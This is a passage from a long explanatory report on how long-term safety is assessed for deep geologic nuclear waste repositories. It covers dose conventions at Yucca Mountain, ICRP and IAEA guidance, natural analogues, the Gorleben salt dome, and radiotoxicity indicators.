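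The proposal would not change the standard of proof in Part 60 or Part 63 because it does not apply to high-level waste, which must still go to a geologic repository. The repository security rule that the NRC abandoned in February would not have changed the standard either. But NRC staff said at the July meeting that transuranic waste and some waste from future reprocessing could probably go to a new kind of "specialized land disposal facility" under Part 61. If Part 61 keeps its present wording, the operator of such a facility would need to provide reasonable assurance for transuranic waste, while DOE needs to show only a reasonable expectation for the transuranic waste at WIPP.

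## What does a dose calculated for the far future mean?

DOE calculated that the mean dose from Yucca Mountain would not exceed about 0.02 mSv a year in the million years after closure. But nobody knows whether anyone will live near the mountain in 100,000 years, what they will eat, or whether doctors will be able to cure cancer. International guidance therefore treats a dose calculated for the far future as an indicator of how well a repository isolates its waste, rather than a forecast of illness.

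### Why a distant dose is not a health forecast

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most countries use in setting radiation limits, does not regard dose estimates beyond several hundred years as measures of harm to health. It calls them "indicators of the protection afforded by the disposal system." ICRP set out this position in Publication 81 (1998), its recommendations on disposing of long-lived waste. J.R. Cooper, a British radiation protection specialist, summarized it for a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in the IAEA's *Issues relating to safety standards on the geological disposal of radioactive waste* (2002).

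Analysts convert a dose into a health risk by multiplying it by a risk factor derived from studies of people in the recent past. According to *Protecting Human Health*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1995 report on Yucca Mountain, each sievert adds about a 5 percent lifetime risk of fatal cancer. At that rate, a dose of 0.15 mSv adds a risk of 0.00015 × 0.05, or about 7.5 in a million.

The factor used to convert a dose into a risk of illness may not hold for people in the distant future. ICRP's draft of Publication 122, *Radiological Protection in Geological Disposal of Long-Lived Solid Radioactive Waste* (2011), notes that scientists have revised this factor before and may do so again. Doctors' ability to cure the resulting illnesses may also change. Nobody can predict which way these changes will go, so ICRP advises relying on present knowledge without treating the result as a count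 of future illnesses.

Even for people alive today, the factor is partly an assumption. Scientists derived it mainly from people who received large doses, such as atomic bomb survivors, and regulators assume that the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose. The National Academies reported no consistent evidence of extra cancers among workers exposed within the legal limits, though such a small effect would be hard to detect among cancers from other causes.

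ICRP holds that future people deserve at least as much protection as people today. For the expected course of events, it therefore recommends the same limit of 0.3 mSv a year no matter how far in the future the dose occurs. Comparing a distant dose with this limit tests whether people today would accept the leak if it were reaching them.

### Prediction and convention at Yucca Mountain

To calculate a dose 100,000 years ahead, DOE has to predict how much radioactivity will reach the groundwater each year, but not who will use the water. EPA's and the NRC's rules specify the user as the reasonably maximally exposed individual, the hypothetical adult modeled on today's residents of Amargosa Valley, who drinks 2 liters of well water a day. They also set the wells' supply at 3,000 acre-feet of water a year, or about 3.7 billion liters. DOE must allow for changes in geology, groundwater and climate,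 but must assume that society, technology and human biology stay as they are.

For drinking water alone, the yearly dose is:

dose = (radioactivity entering the water ÷ volume of water) × amount drunk × dose per unit swallowed

Suppose 500 million becquerels of iodine-129 enter the water in a year (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Spread through 3.7 billion liters, it comes to about 0.135 becquerels per liter. The person drinks 730 liters a year and swallows about 99 becquerels. Each becquerel of iodine-129 gives an adult about 0.00011 mSv, so the dose is about 0.01 mSv.

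In this example, DOE would have to predict only the 500 million becquerels. If the rules had specified 300 acre-feet instead of 3,000, and all the iodine still entered that smaller volume, the same leak would produce a dose of 0.1 mSv.

Because of these conventions, DOE needs no evidence that farmers will be pumping 3,000 acre-feet in 100,000 years. It must still support its predictions about corrosion and groundwater well enough to give the NRC a reasonable expectation of compliance.

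Some of the conventions probably overstate the dose, since the valley may be empty by then, or its residents may test and treat their water. Others could understate it, because a small community might pump less water and so dilute the contamination less, and people in a desert might drink more than 2 liters a day.

Other countries use similar conventions. According to the IAEA's 2012 guide *The Safety Case and Safety Assessment for the Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, analysts generally assume that future people will have present-day habits, because nobody can predict their behavior with any certainty. Analysts may also calculate the dose only for adults, because the contamination would probably change little over a person's lifetime, most of which is spent as an adult.

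The guide makes an exception where present habits would clearly not fit the assumed climate. At Yucca Mountain, DOE must model a wetter climate but keep the diet and way of life of people who now live in a desert.

### One assumed borehole

Congress asked the National Academies whether scientists could predict the probability of people breaking into the repository over 10,000 years. The Academies found no scientific basis for such predictions and, in the summary of their report, *Yucca Mountain Standards*, advised against a risk-based calculation of the harm from intrusion.

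EPA instead has DOE assume that one borehole is drilled through a corroded waste package with present-day methods. DOE calculates the dose to the same hypothetical person, who lives about 18 kilometers away. It counts only the radioactivity that water carries down the hole, and leaves out any waste that the drill brings to the surface and any dose to the drilling crew.

EPA adopted a different convention for WIPP, which lies in a region with oil and gas wells. DOE must assume that drilling there will continue at the average rate of the past 100 years, so drilling has a probability and contributes to the calculated releases. That rate comes from data, but using it for the next 10,000 years is as much a convention as the single borehole.

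ICRP also sees no scientific basis for predicting future drilling and advises regulators to consider only its consequences. According to Cooper's summary in the IAEA proceedings, ICRP does not want regulators to compare those consequences with the 0.3 mSv limit, because drilling bypasses the barriers that the limit is used to improve.

The IAEA's safety requirements for disposal, SSR-5, set separate dose levels for people living around the site. If intrusion would give them less than 1 mSv a year, the developer does not have to do more to prevent it or limit its effects. Between 1 and 20 mSv, the developer should make reasonable efforts to prevent intrusion or limit its effects through the design. Above 20 mSv, the developer should consider other ways of disposing of the waste.

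The US rule applies the ordinary limits of 0.15 and 1 mSv to the borehole, which makes it look much stricter, but it leaves out the people who would probably receive the largest doses. A repository can therefore pass the test and still be dangerous to anyone who drills into it. The test shows only whether the groundwater stays safe enough after a drill pierces one package and the rock beneath it. For deep repositories in general, the IAEA describes intrusion scenarios as "speculative and somewhat arbitrary" and advises care in comparing their results with those of other scenarios.

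### Why the National Academies trusted the rock more than the people

The National Academies thought it possible to assess only the physical behavior of the site over a million years. They thought people could extrapolate human activity with reasonable confidence for only decades or, at most, a few hundred years.

The volcanic rock at the site is about 13 million years old, so geologists can study a past more than ten times as long as the period they have to assess. The physical laws governing groundwater will also be the same in 100,000 years. Written history is far shorter than the geological record, and nobody knows of comparable laws for predicting where people will settle or how they will farm.

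The National Academies thought a standard was still possible. They identified the questions that science could not answer and that required a policy judgment. They wanted EPA to choose the assumptions about future people through rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and responds to public comments.

They recommended protecting a "critical group," a small number of people with similar habits who face the highest risk. DOE would compare the group's average risk with the limit, so that one person's very unusual diet could not determine whether the repository passed. EPA specified a single person instead.

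### How trust falls with time

Predictions about people become unreliable first, within a few centuries at most. Predictions about the surface environment are not much more reliable, because soils, streams and crops depend on what people do as well as on the climate. Analysts therefore use a "reference biosphere," a standard description of the land and how people use it, to convert radioactivity in groundwater into a dose.

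Climate is easier to assess. Scientists can tell from traces of past ice ages how wet or cold a region may become, though not exactly when. Some assessments therefore calculate doses for one or more possible future climates, including glacial periods, according to the IAEA.

Engineers can test the metal of a waste package for decades, but they must extrapolate to thousands of years. The IAEA advises basing the safety argument on the packages for as long as analysts can confidently expect them to contain everything, and after that on slower processes, such as the dissolving of the waste and the movement of groundwater. In a Belgian design for disposal in clay, analysts expect the engineered barriers to contain the waste completely for some thousands of years, while it is hot, and the clay to slow whatever escapes afterward. If the clay holds radionuclides back for much longer than that, an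 error of a few centuries in the estimated life of a package makes little difference.

Predictions about the rock can usually extend furthest into the future, but only if the rock is deep enough. According to the IAEA, estimates for mining waste left on the surface may become meaningless after 1,000 years. For a deep repository, models may still give meaningful upper bounds on the dose for tens of thousands of years and beyond. These bounds limit how high the dose could be but do not predict its actual value.

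Analysts may have a useful estimate of how fast groundwater will move 100,000 years from now but no idea who will drink it. If they had to guess at future societies, those guesses could affect the calculated dose more than the repository's performance. They therefore assume the same person in every calculation, so that differences between the results come from the repository and its surroundings.

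### Criteria that change with time

Some countries respond to falling confidence by changing the test. The National Academies listed the criteria that countries were using in 1990. Canada limited the risk to one in a million a year for 10,000 years, and after that ruled out only a sudden and dramatic increase. Germany required dose calculations for 10,000 years, but allowed for some assessment of how well the site would isolate waste later. Switzerland applied its limit of 0.1 mSv a year at any time. Germany has since extended its assessment period to a million years.

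Finland limits the dose for the first several thousand years. After that, it limits how fast radionuclides may enter the surface environment, so the developer does not have to describe who will live there. The IAEA had suggested in 1994 that different indicators might suit different periods, with divisions at 10,000 and one million years.

The United States still uses dose after 10,000 years, but raises the limit to 1 mSv a year. ICRP recommends that a member of the public receive no more than 1 mSv a year from all artificial sources, apart from medical care. In 1990, countries were allotting 5 to 30 percent of this to high-level waste, whereas the US limit for the period after 10,000 years lets one repository use all of it.

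A higher limit gives DOE more room for error in its calculations for the far future, but it also lets a repository pass with a larger expected dose. ICRP instead recommends keeping the limit at 0.3 mSv and treating it as a reference value after several hundred years, so that regulators can also consider other arguments. The IAEA similarly allows regulators to put less emphasis on later results, and recommends simplified estimates and qualitative arguments for any hazard that remains after the calculations end.

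ICRP's approach fits the reason for the change better, because confidence in the calculated dose declines with time, while the harm a given dose would do to someone like us does not. But it gives the regulator more discretion. A developer could ask for leniency whenever a distant dose was slightly above the criterion, and an opponent could ask for rejection when it was slightly below. With EPA's limit, both sides at least know in advance what result DOE must achieve.

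### Why compare an indicator with a legal limit?

According to ICRP, a repository can be rejected because its calculated dose is too high, even if that dose does not predict what anyone will receive. Designers need to compare the protection that different designs offer and judge whether it is acceptable by today's standards, and they can do this without knowing the health of distant populations.

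Car makers use crash-test dummies in a similar way. Crashing two cars with the same dummy can show which one protects people better and where each is weak, even though the dummy does not predict any particular driver's injuries. Crash tests have one advantage over dose calculations, because engineers can check them against real accidents, and nobody will be able to check a dose calculated for 100,000 years ahead.

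Analysts can also use a calculated dose to find weaknesses in a design. If the dose rises sharply when they assume that the packages fail early, for example, DOE knows that it is relying heavily on the packages. This test doesn't require any knowledge of the people who will live nearby.

Using the calculated dose to pass or fail a repository is harder to defend. Suppose that, under the assumptions in the rules, a hypothetical design A gives 0.04 mSv a year through drinking water and 0.01 mSv a year through locally grown food, while design B, which releases different radionuclides, gives 0.01 mSv a year through water and 0.03 mSv a year through food.

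| Assumption about future people | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| As the rules specify | 0.05 mSv | 0.04 mSv |
| One-fifth as much water to dilute the release | 0.25 mSv | 0.20 mSv |
| Three times as much local food | 0.07 mSv | 0.10 mSv |

With less water, B is still the better design, but both exceed the limit of 0.15 mSv. With more local food, A becomes the better design. A convention that affects both designs equally can change whether either is legal without changing which is better.

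Regulators nevertheless need a dose limit, because otherwise DOE could choose the best of several poor designs and call it safe. The limit makes sense if they read the calculated dose as what people like today's residents would receive if they lived above the contaminated water and drank it. A government that would not let its present citizens receive such a dose has a good reason to reject the repository, even if it does not know whether anyone will live there.

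The definition of reasonable expectation requires the NRC to be satisfied that "compliance will be achieved." This can only mean that the dose to a person specified by rule will stay below the limit. Someone with a shallower well closer to the mountain could receive more than the limit without making the finding wrong. Most people will read the finding differently, and a resident of Amargosa Valley could easily take it as a promise that nobody will ever receive more than the limit.

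A convention can also hide uncertainty. DOE's 300 dose histories all assume that people drink 2 liters of water a day and pump 3,000 acre-feet a year. The spread of results therefore leaves out uncertainty about these amounts, and that uncertainty may be larger than some of those included. Opponents cannot raise it at a licensing hearing as a reason to reject the repository, because the rules have already set both amounts. They could object when the agencies were writing the rules.

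This is more serious when the calculated dose is close to the limit. DOE's highest mean dose after 10,000 years is one-fiftieth of the limit. The water supply would have to shrink from 3,000 acre-feet to about 60, and still contain all the contamination, for weaker dilution alone to bring the dose from groundwater up to the limit. Wells pumping that little water would probably miss much of the contamination. But a repository whose calculated dose was four-fifths of its limit would fail with a slightly smaller water supply.

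Regulators could answer much of the objection by asking for dose estimates for more than one kind of person. The IAEA advises analysts to consider a range of people who might receive a dose, and to explain whether each result is meant to be compared with a legal limit or is only an illustration. DOE could publish both the official figure and the dose to someone who uses a small private well, and the NRC could still judge compliance by the official figure.

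## Why does international guidance ask for several kinds of argument?

No one can check a dose calculated for the year 100,000 against the real one. International guidance therefore asks developers, the organizations that plan and build repositories, to support their calculations with other evidence, such as the history of the rock or the condition of metals buried centuries ago. The guidance also asks for several kinds of argument because no single one works for the whole life of a repository. An argument based on intact canisters, for example, no longer applies once they have corroded.

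### From validated models to confidence for the next decision

In the 1990s, specialists disagreed about what it meant to "validate" a repository model. Some programs used the word to mean that the model was good enough for the decision at hand, while other scientists used it to mean that the model's predictions were provably correct. Critics replied that nobody could prove such predictions for a repository, because nobody can fully describe a body of rock and groundwater that climate and people may disturb.

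The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, asked a group of specialists to address the problem. *Confidence in the Long-term Safety of Deep Geological Repositories* (1999), the group's report, agreed that a complete description was impossible but said that decision-makers did not need one. The group preferred to write about evaluating and enhancing confidence instead of validation. It defined having confidence in a set of conclusions as having judged them to be well supported.

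How well supported the arguments must be depends on the decision. A minor design change commits little money, so it needs less support than a decision to build. In Sweden's eight-stage plan, which the group used as an example, the developer writes a safety report for each stage and places a small part of the waste underground before asking permission to dispose of the rest.

Such a sequence can take decades. In Finland, the waste company Posiva used a 1999 safety assessment to apply for a "decision in principle" on its repository. It applied for an operating license in December 2021, and the authorities granted the license on October 22, 2026, according to the French waste agency Andra's *Finlande : l'autorisation d'exploiter le stockage géologique profond, une première mondiale* (2026).

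Working in stages is sensible as long as new evidence can still stop the project. It protects people less if each approval relies on a promise that the next stage will settle the open questions, especially once the developer has spent so much that turning back is hard. The decision to seal the tunnels cannot rely on such a promise, because no later stage follows it.

In a footnote, the 1999 group compared "sufficient confidence" to the NRC's reasonable assurance and called EPA's reasonable expectation a similar concept. This somewhat supports the NRC's later statement in court that its two standards were the same in substance, although the group did not analyze the US rules.

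The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Establishing and Communicating Confidence in the Safety of Deep Geologic Disposal* (2002) used answers from 20 organizations in 12 countries to compile a "tool box" of arguments already in use. It defined multiple lines of reasoning as complementary arguments that use different approaches or sources of evidence. Each line need not cover every aspect of safety or be fully independent of the others.

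Two Nuclear Energy Agency brochures then turned this into general advice. *Post-closure Safety Case for Geological Repositories* (2004) said that complementary arguments could make up for shortcomings in any single one. Its replacement, *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013), added that using several lines of evidence avoids relying too heavily on one.

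The 2013 brochure also dropped general reasons for burying waste, which had been on the 2004 list of complementary arguments. One such reason was the risk that society will not remain stable enough to look after the waste on the surface. These are reasons to look for a site, but they do not show that a particular site is safe.

### What the IAEA recommends, and how binding it is

The IAEA's 2012 guide SSG-23 recommends that developers complement their calculations with other lines of reasoning, including qualitative ones. It suggests natural analogues, simplified calculations, and studies of a site's past groundwater, climate and earth movements.

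Under SSG-23, a calculated dose below the limit is not enough for a regulator to accept a safety case, because the developer must also meet other requirements, such as providing more than one safety function. But the regulator need not reject a repository just because the dose could exceed the limit in some unlikely circumstances.

The guide also tells developers to discuss findings that contradict their case. Without this advice, asking for many arguments could do more harm than good, because a developer could collect ten favorable ones and leave out a measurement that contradicts the case.

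SSG-23 is advisory. The IAEA uses "shall" in its safety requirements and "should" in its guides, and a country may replace the measures in a guide with equivalent ones. Under the IAEA's statute, its standards bind the agency and countries carrying out projects with its help. Other countries decide whether to adopt them, although some treaties contain similar requirements that bind their members. The Nuclear Energy Agency's reports also have no legal force. DOE would therefore not break US law by ignoring this guidance, though the NRC's own rules also allow for qualitative evidence.

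GlobalSpec's catalog of technical standards lists the 2012 IAEA guide as active and current. A separate IAEA proposal, *The Safety Case and Safety Assessment for the Predisposal Management*, would revise a 2013 companion guide about waste not yet in a repository.

### How widely countries use these arguments

In 2006 the Nuclear Energy Agency sent a questionnaire about safety cases to its members' waste organizations and regulators. Nineteen organizations in 11 countries replied. *International Experiences in Safety Cases for Geological Repositories (INTESC)* (2009) gives the results, and the table combines them with those from the 2002 report.

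| Practice | How common | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Formal quality assurance plan | All programs | 2009 |
| Repeated rounds of design and assessment | All programs | 2009 |
| Both single-value and probabilistic calculations | Most safety analyses | 2009 |
| Calculations with a barrier weakened or missing | Most safety cases | 2002 |
| Natural analogues or past groundwater | Most participants | 2002 |
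| Several barriers | Normal, though not a strict rule everywhere | 2009 |

The organizations in the 2009 survey belonged to the expert group that had worked on the 2004 brochure, so it is not surprising that their practice matched the brochure's advice. The match does not show that the advice is good.

Regulators were less satisfied in the earlier survey, and several told the Nuclear Energy Agency that the assessments they had reviewed offered too few lines of reasoning. Some participants also noticed that reviewers criticized qualitative arguments less than calculations. This may be because a reviewer can recalculate a dose and find a mistake, but would find it much harder to refute a claim that a site is "robust."

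### The site, the design and the barriers

Developers can argue that their site and design prevent harmful processes or slow them down. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 1999 group described two ways to do this. A developer can choose simple, well-understood surroundings, such as rock with an uneventful history and no valuable minerals to attract drillers. It can also add margin to the design, for example by making a barrier thicker than necessary or dividing the waste among many packages, so that one defective package releases little.

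Some of these arguments need hardly any modeling. A mass-balance argument shows that a harmful reaction must stop because one of its ingredients will run out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the clay around a copper canister contains enough sulfide to corrode 1 millimeter of copper, and the canister wall is 50 millimeters thick. If the corrosion is even, the canister survives whether the sulfide takes 100 years or 100,000 to react. The developer does not need to know the corrosion rate, but has to show that groundwater will not bring in much more sulfide.

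Such arguments can rule out particular failures, but they do not provide an estimate of the radiation dose. A site can be geologically stable and still release too much radioactivity if water moves through it quickly.

A sealed repository combines barriers that fail in different ways, such as waste that dissolves slowly, a metal canister, a layer of clay and the rock. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2002 report acknowledges that these barriers cannot be fully independent, but a fault in one should not seriously endanger the whole system.

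Analysts test this by weakening or removing barriers in their models. Some have assumed that all the canisters fail, and others that the rock retains no radioactive material. In one scenario, a large rock movement in year 30,000, after an ice age, breaks canisters, displaces the clay and speeds up the groundwater.

A calculation that leaves out one barrier shows how much protection the others would still give. The rock movement calculation is a harder test because a single event damages several barriers at once. Neither calculation shows how likely the damage is, and both can mislead if the rest of the model is unrealistic. For example, DOE's drip shields looked almost useless because of a pessimistic assumption elsewhere in its model.

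### Simple calculations and experiments

A short calculation can reveal a mistake in a complicated model. Suppose groundwater takes 1,000 years to flow from a repository to a well, and plutonium-239 moves 100 times more slowly because it sticks to the rock. The plutonium then takes about 100,000 years to arrive, which is a little over four half-lives, so about 6 percent of it remains. If the full model shows 60 percent arriving, the modelers have to find out why. The full model may contain a programming error, or it may include a fast path that the simple calculation left out.

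Agreement between the two is weaker evidence. If both use the same wrong speed for the groundwater, they will agree on the wrong answer.

Experiments can correct a model's inputs. In a laboratory, scientists can measure how fast a metal corrodes or how strongly plutonium sticks to a mineral. In underground laboratories, they can repeat these measurements in real rock and show that engineers can build what they have designed. Modelers can also predict an experiment's outcome and compare the prediction with the result.

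The main weakness of experiments is that they are short. One organization told the Nuclear Energy Agency that it trusted its models of radionuclide movement partly because continued field tests had revealed no new mechanisms that it needed to add. This is a good argument about processes that act within decades, but it provides little evidence about a process that takes centuries to begin.

### Natural analogues

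Natural analogues provide evidence about periods too long for any experiment to cover. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2002 report, several programs have cited the uranium deposits at Cigar Lake in Canada and Oklo in Gabon. The programs use these deposits to argue that uranium oxide, the main ingredient of spent fuel, and many fission products can stay in place for billions of years "in certain geochemical environments."

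That qualification matters for Yucca Mountain, where the tunnels would lie above the water table and air could reach the waste. The 1999 group considered deep groundwater with little oxygen favorable because most radionuclides dissolve poorly in it. Uranium oxide dissolves more easily when oxygen is present, so the ore deposits are better evidence for a repository in wet, oxygen-poor rock than for the one DOE proposed.

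Other analogues are closer to Yucca Mountain's dry conditions. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2009 report mentions materials in Egyptian tombs that are more than 5,000 years old, and rock shelters in Nevada that have preserved human and animal remains for more than 10,000 years. These sites show that dry openings in rock can protect fragile things for thousands of years. However, none of them held anything like spent fuel, which would heat the surrounding rock and change how water moves through it.

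The same report uses Roman nails to explain how developers can claim too much. Some nails have survived in ground with little oxygen, and even one of them shows that metal can resist corrosion for a thousand years or more. But if the vast majority of Roman nails have rusted away, the survivors don't show that every steel container in a repository will last 2,000 years. For example, if one buried nail in 1,000 had survived and steel containers lasted at the same rate, only 10 out of 10,000 containers would still be intact.

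Ore deposits raise a similar problem because geologists find the ones that survived, while those that dissolved long ago may have left little to find. A surviving deposit shows that uranium can stay in place, but not how often it does.

Developers can learn more from an analogue by measuring it carefully. For example, some have used data from natural sites to limit the range of solubilities in their models. To do this, they need to know the chemistry of the natural site and the repository well enough to show that the comparison is fair.

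### The site's own past

Studying the history of the site itself avoids some of these mismatches. Scientists can use isotopes in the groundwater to estimate how long ago it fell as rain. They can also trace how far natural uranium and thorium have moved through the rock. In some clays, these elements have moved extremely slowly.

Scientists can also test models against past conditions. If a groundwater model starts from the conditions of an earlier climate and reproduces the water chemistry found today, scientists have more reason to trust its predictions. At Yucca Mountain, water chemistry helped them narrow their estimates of how fast water moves through the rock above the water table. A site's history can also reveal problems, such as the fast paths for rainwater that chlorine-36 revealed there.

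The Nuclear Energy Agency warned in 2002 that the age of groundwater does not directly give the time water would take to travel from the repository to the surface. Water in tiny pores may be very old while a crack a few meters away carries recent rain. The site also had no tunnels, shafts or hot waste in the past, so its history cannot show how the rock will respond to them.

### Uncertainty, quality assurance and review

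Developers also have to argue that what they do not know will not make the repository unsafe. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2013 brochure lists five ways to deal with an uncertainty:

- Show that it does not affect safety.
- Calculate its effect, for example by running the model with a range of values.
- Use a value that overstates the harm.
- Rule out the uncertain event because it is very unlikely or would do very little harm.
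- Agree on a convention, such as a hypothetical person with present-day habits.

All five work only for uncertainties that someone has noticed. To find others, developers can compare their list of features, events and processes with international lists. They can also publish their own list and ask outsiders what is missing. These steps reduce the chance of overlooking something, but they will not reveal a process that nobody has thought of.

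Many developers add that their assumptions are pessimistic, so the real repository will probably perform better than calculated. Both brochures accept this as an argument for safety, but warn that readers may take pessimism as a sign of ignorance. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Agency also called pessimism "greatly to be preferred to optimism," but it left those words out in 2013. The later text is slightly closer to reasonable expectation, under which analysts study the full range of reasonable values.

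Quality assurance lets a reviewer trace each number in the assessment to its source. SSG-23 recommends recording who made each assumption, when, and on what basis. A reviewer might then discover that a corrosion rate came from a five-year test in water much less salty than the site's water. Good records make such a mistake easier to find, but they do not prevent it.

Independent reviewers can question assumptions that the developer's own staff have stopped noticing. The IAEA recommends choosing reviewers who did not help write the safety case and have no financial or political interest in the result. It also recommends keeping a written record of how they were chosen, what they found, how the developer responded, and whether the response satisfied them. The record matters because the developer may select the reviewers and decide what they examine.

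Reviewers also depend heavily on the developer's data, as NRC staff did at Yucca Mountain. Peer review of the developer's papers at scientific journals can help, but only in part. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2009 report, much of the information from a repository program is too detailed and site-specific for a journal to publish.

### Four arguments for one claim at Gorleben

The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2013 brochure includes an example from Gorleben, a salt dome that Germany was considering for a repository. A salt dome is a mass of salt that has pushed up through the rocks above it. The claim is that the salt will stay intact over the long term and so keep water away from the waste. The first two columns of the table summarize the evidence for this claim.

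| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped brine and gas, and the pattern of bromine in the salt, show that outside water has not reached the inner salt for more than 200 million years | Undisturbed salt keeps water out | Whether water could enter through new shafts and tunnels |
| The salt contains very little water and slowly flows under pressure, and tests around a 90-year-old mine tunnel show damaged salt resealing | Salt can close the gaps that mining creates | Whether every gap and shaft seal will stay closed |
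| Molten basalt once forced its way into a salt formation and did little damage | Salt withstands high temperatures | How salt responds to heat from waste near tunnels |
| Groundwater dissolves less than 40 meters of the dome in a million years | The dome will last a long time | Whether a future climate could speed this up |

If 300 meters of salt lay between the waste and the dissolving surface, water would need at least 7.5 million years to dissolve it at the last rate given. An ice sheet could erode the dome faster, but according to the brochure, even strong erosion beneath a glacier affected only a very small part of it.

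The first two arguments complement each other. The salt's history covers 200 million years but includes no mining, while the tests around the old tunnel show how salt behaves after mining, but only over 90 years.

None of the four gives a dose, so the developer still has to calculate one. They support one of the assumptions behind that calculation, that little water will reach the waste. They do not address whether people might someday drill into the dome or mine its salt.

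The claim is specific enough that scientists can tell what evidence would count against it. If they found recent rainwater trapped in the inner salt, the developer would have to explain how it got there, and more successful tests of how salt flows would not remove the problem.

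## What can be measured besides dose?

None of the Gorleben arguments gives a dose. Calculating a dose also produces two useful intermediate numbers: how much radioactivity leaves the rock each year, and how concentrated it is after dilution in water. Analysts can compare either number with the natural radioactivity in rock and water without going on to calculate a dose.

Stopping the calculation before dose leaves out the least reliable guesses. Analysts can calculate the amount of radioactive material leaving the rock each year, called a flux, without assuming anything about wells, rivers or diets. To calculate a concentration, they have to know how much water there is, but not who will drink it. The IAEA's *Safety indicators in different time frames* (1994) arranges these quantities in a hierarchy, from the flux through each barrier up to effects on health. Uncertainty grows at each step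 because the models have to include more processes.

Flux is a poor measure of harm. The same flux would give people much higher doses if it entered a small aquifer that supplies one village than if it entered a large river. The IAEA's *Safety indicators for the safety assessment of radioactive waste disposal* (2003) therefore recommends concentration and flux only as complements to dose and risk. At that time, countries had not agreed on whether or how to use them.

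### Safety indicators and performance indicators

A flux means little without a number to compare it with. In the European Union's SPIN project, specialists from seven countries tested possible indicators. Their report, Becker, Buhmann and colleagues (2002), *Testing of Safety and Performance Indicators (SPIN)*, defines a safety indicator as a calculated quantity that covers the whole repository and all its radionuclides and that analysts can compare with a reference value relevant to safety. Dose is one example, and its reference value is the legal limit.

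A performance indicator shows what a barrier or the whole system does, and it needs no reference value. For example, engineers might calculate how long plutonium takes to cross a layer of clay, then use the result to choose between two thicknesses.

To add different radionuclides together, analysts need a common scale, because a swallowed becquerel of iodine-129 gives about 190 times the dose of a swallowed becquerel of carbon-14. They multiply each activity by an ingestion dose coefficient, *D*, which is the dose an adult receives over 50 years from swallowing one becquerel. The result is the radiotoxicity, in sieverts. If *c* is the activity of a radionuclide in a cubic meter of water, and *s* is the activity that leaves the rock in a year, then, summing over all radionuclides:

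radiotoxicity concentration = Σ *c* × *D* (Sv per cubic meter)

radiotoxicity flux = Σ *s* × *D* (Sv per year)

The concentration is the dose a person would get from drinking a cubic meter of the water. The flux is the dose a person would get from swallowing everything that leaves the rock in a year. Nobody could do that, so a flux of 1 Sv a year is far less alarming than a dose of 1 Sv.

### Iodine from waste and uranium from rock

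As an invented example, suppose a repository releases 10 million becquerels of iodine-129 a year, and groundwater carries 100 million becquerels of natural uranium-238 a year out of the surrounding rock.

Iodine-129: 10,000,000 × 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 Sv a year

Uranium-238: 100,000,000 × 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ = 4.5 Sv a year

The iodine has a tenth of the uranium's activity but about a quarter of its radiotoxicity. If nothing else left the rock, the repository would raise the total flux from 4.5 to 5.6 Sv a year.

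The comparison shows that the repository's release is smaller than the natural release already occurring in the area, but not what dose anyone would receive or whether the natural release is harmless. The two releases may also reach the surface in different places. The uranium might seep out across a whole valley while the iodine reaches a single well.

The result also depends on how analysts count the uranium. Uranium-238 decays through a series of other radionuclides, including radium-226 and polonium-210, which are more toxic. Becker and colleagues included the longer-lived ones and assumed that each was as active as the uranium itself. This raises the coefficient 55-fold, to 2.48 × 10⁻⁶ Sv per becquerel. The natural flux in the example then becomes 248 Sv a year, and the iodine adds less than half a percent. Groundwater often contains these radionuclides in quite different proportions,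 so the larger figure is only a first approximation.

### Comparing the waste with uranium ore

Analysts can also compare the radiotoxicity of the waste itself with that of uranium ore. The crossover time is how long the waste takes to decay to the radiotoxicity of a chosen amount of ore. The IAEA suggested in 2003 that canister lifetime can serve as a safety indicator, with the crossover time as its reference value, if the canisters are expected to last about that long or longer.

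The SPIN data give a rough crossover time. A ton of Finnish spent fuel contains about 13 trillion becquerels of plutonium-239, with a radiotoxicity of 3.25 million Sv. If making the fuel took eight tons of natural uranium, that uranium and its decay products in the ore would have a radiotoxicity of about 250,000 Sv. The plutonium would have to decay to one-thirteenth of its original amount to match this, which takes about 89,000 years. Other radionuclides in the fuel would make the true crossover later. Assuming half as much uranium would add one plutonium half-life, or 24,000 years.

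Radiotoxicity is a poor guide to what will escape. The iodine-129 in the same ton of fuel has a radiotoxicity of only about 140 Sv, less than one twenty-thousandth of the plutonium's. Yet Becker and colleagues found that iodine-129 usually contributed most to the radiotoxicity leaving spent fuel repositories, because it dissolves easily and hardly sticks to clay or granite. A crossover time measures how long the waste as a whole is more hazardous than ore, but a repository could release iodine long before or after that time.

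### What each barrier does

Transport time explains why iodine matters more than plutonium. Analysts compare a radionuclide's half-life with the time it takes to cross a barrier. After ten half-lives, about a thousandth of the radionuclide remains. The table uses results for a Spanish repository design in granite, where a layer of clay, called the buffer, surrounds each waste package.

| Radionuclide | Half-life | Time through the clay | Time through the granite | Half-lives in transit |
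|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-129 | 15.7 million years | 73 years | 8,400 years | 0.0005 |
| Cesium-135 | 2.3 million years | 34,000 years | 3.0 million years | 1.3 |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,000 years | 1.4 million years | 30 million years | About 1,300 |

Almost all the plutonium-239 would decay before it got through the clay, but almost none of the iodine would. The travel time is proportional to the square of the clay's thickness, so doubling the thickness would hold the iodine for about 290 years instead of 73, which is still far too short for much of it to decay.

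Another performance indicator is the share of the original inventory that the repository keeps from reaching the surface environment:

share retained = 1 − (total activity released ÷ initial activity)

The retained share includes radionuclides that decay on the way. Analysts can calculate it for a single radionuclide, or for all of them together using radiotoxicity. In the Spanish study, less than one-millionth of the initial radiotoxicity reached the surface environment within 10 million years. In a Finnish study of one defective canister, the share released was about 1.5 millionths after a million years, but 98 percent of the canister's iodine-129 escaped. A developer who published only the total could give the impression that the barriers retain all radionuclides equally well.

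The total also makes the barriers look more effective than they are, because most of the initial radiotoxicity would decay even if the waste lay on the surface. After 10 million years, between 0.1 and 1 percent of the remaining radiotoxicity had reached the surface environment. That share is small, but more than a thousand times larger than one-millionth.

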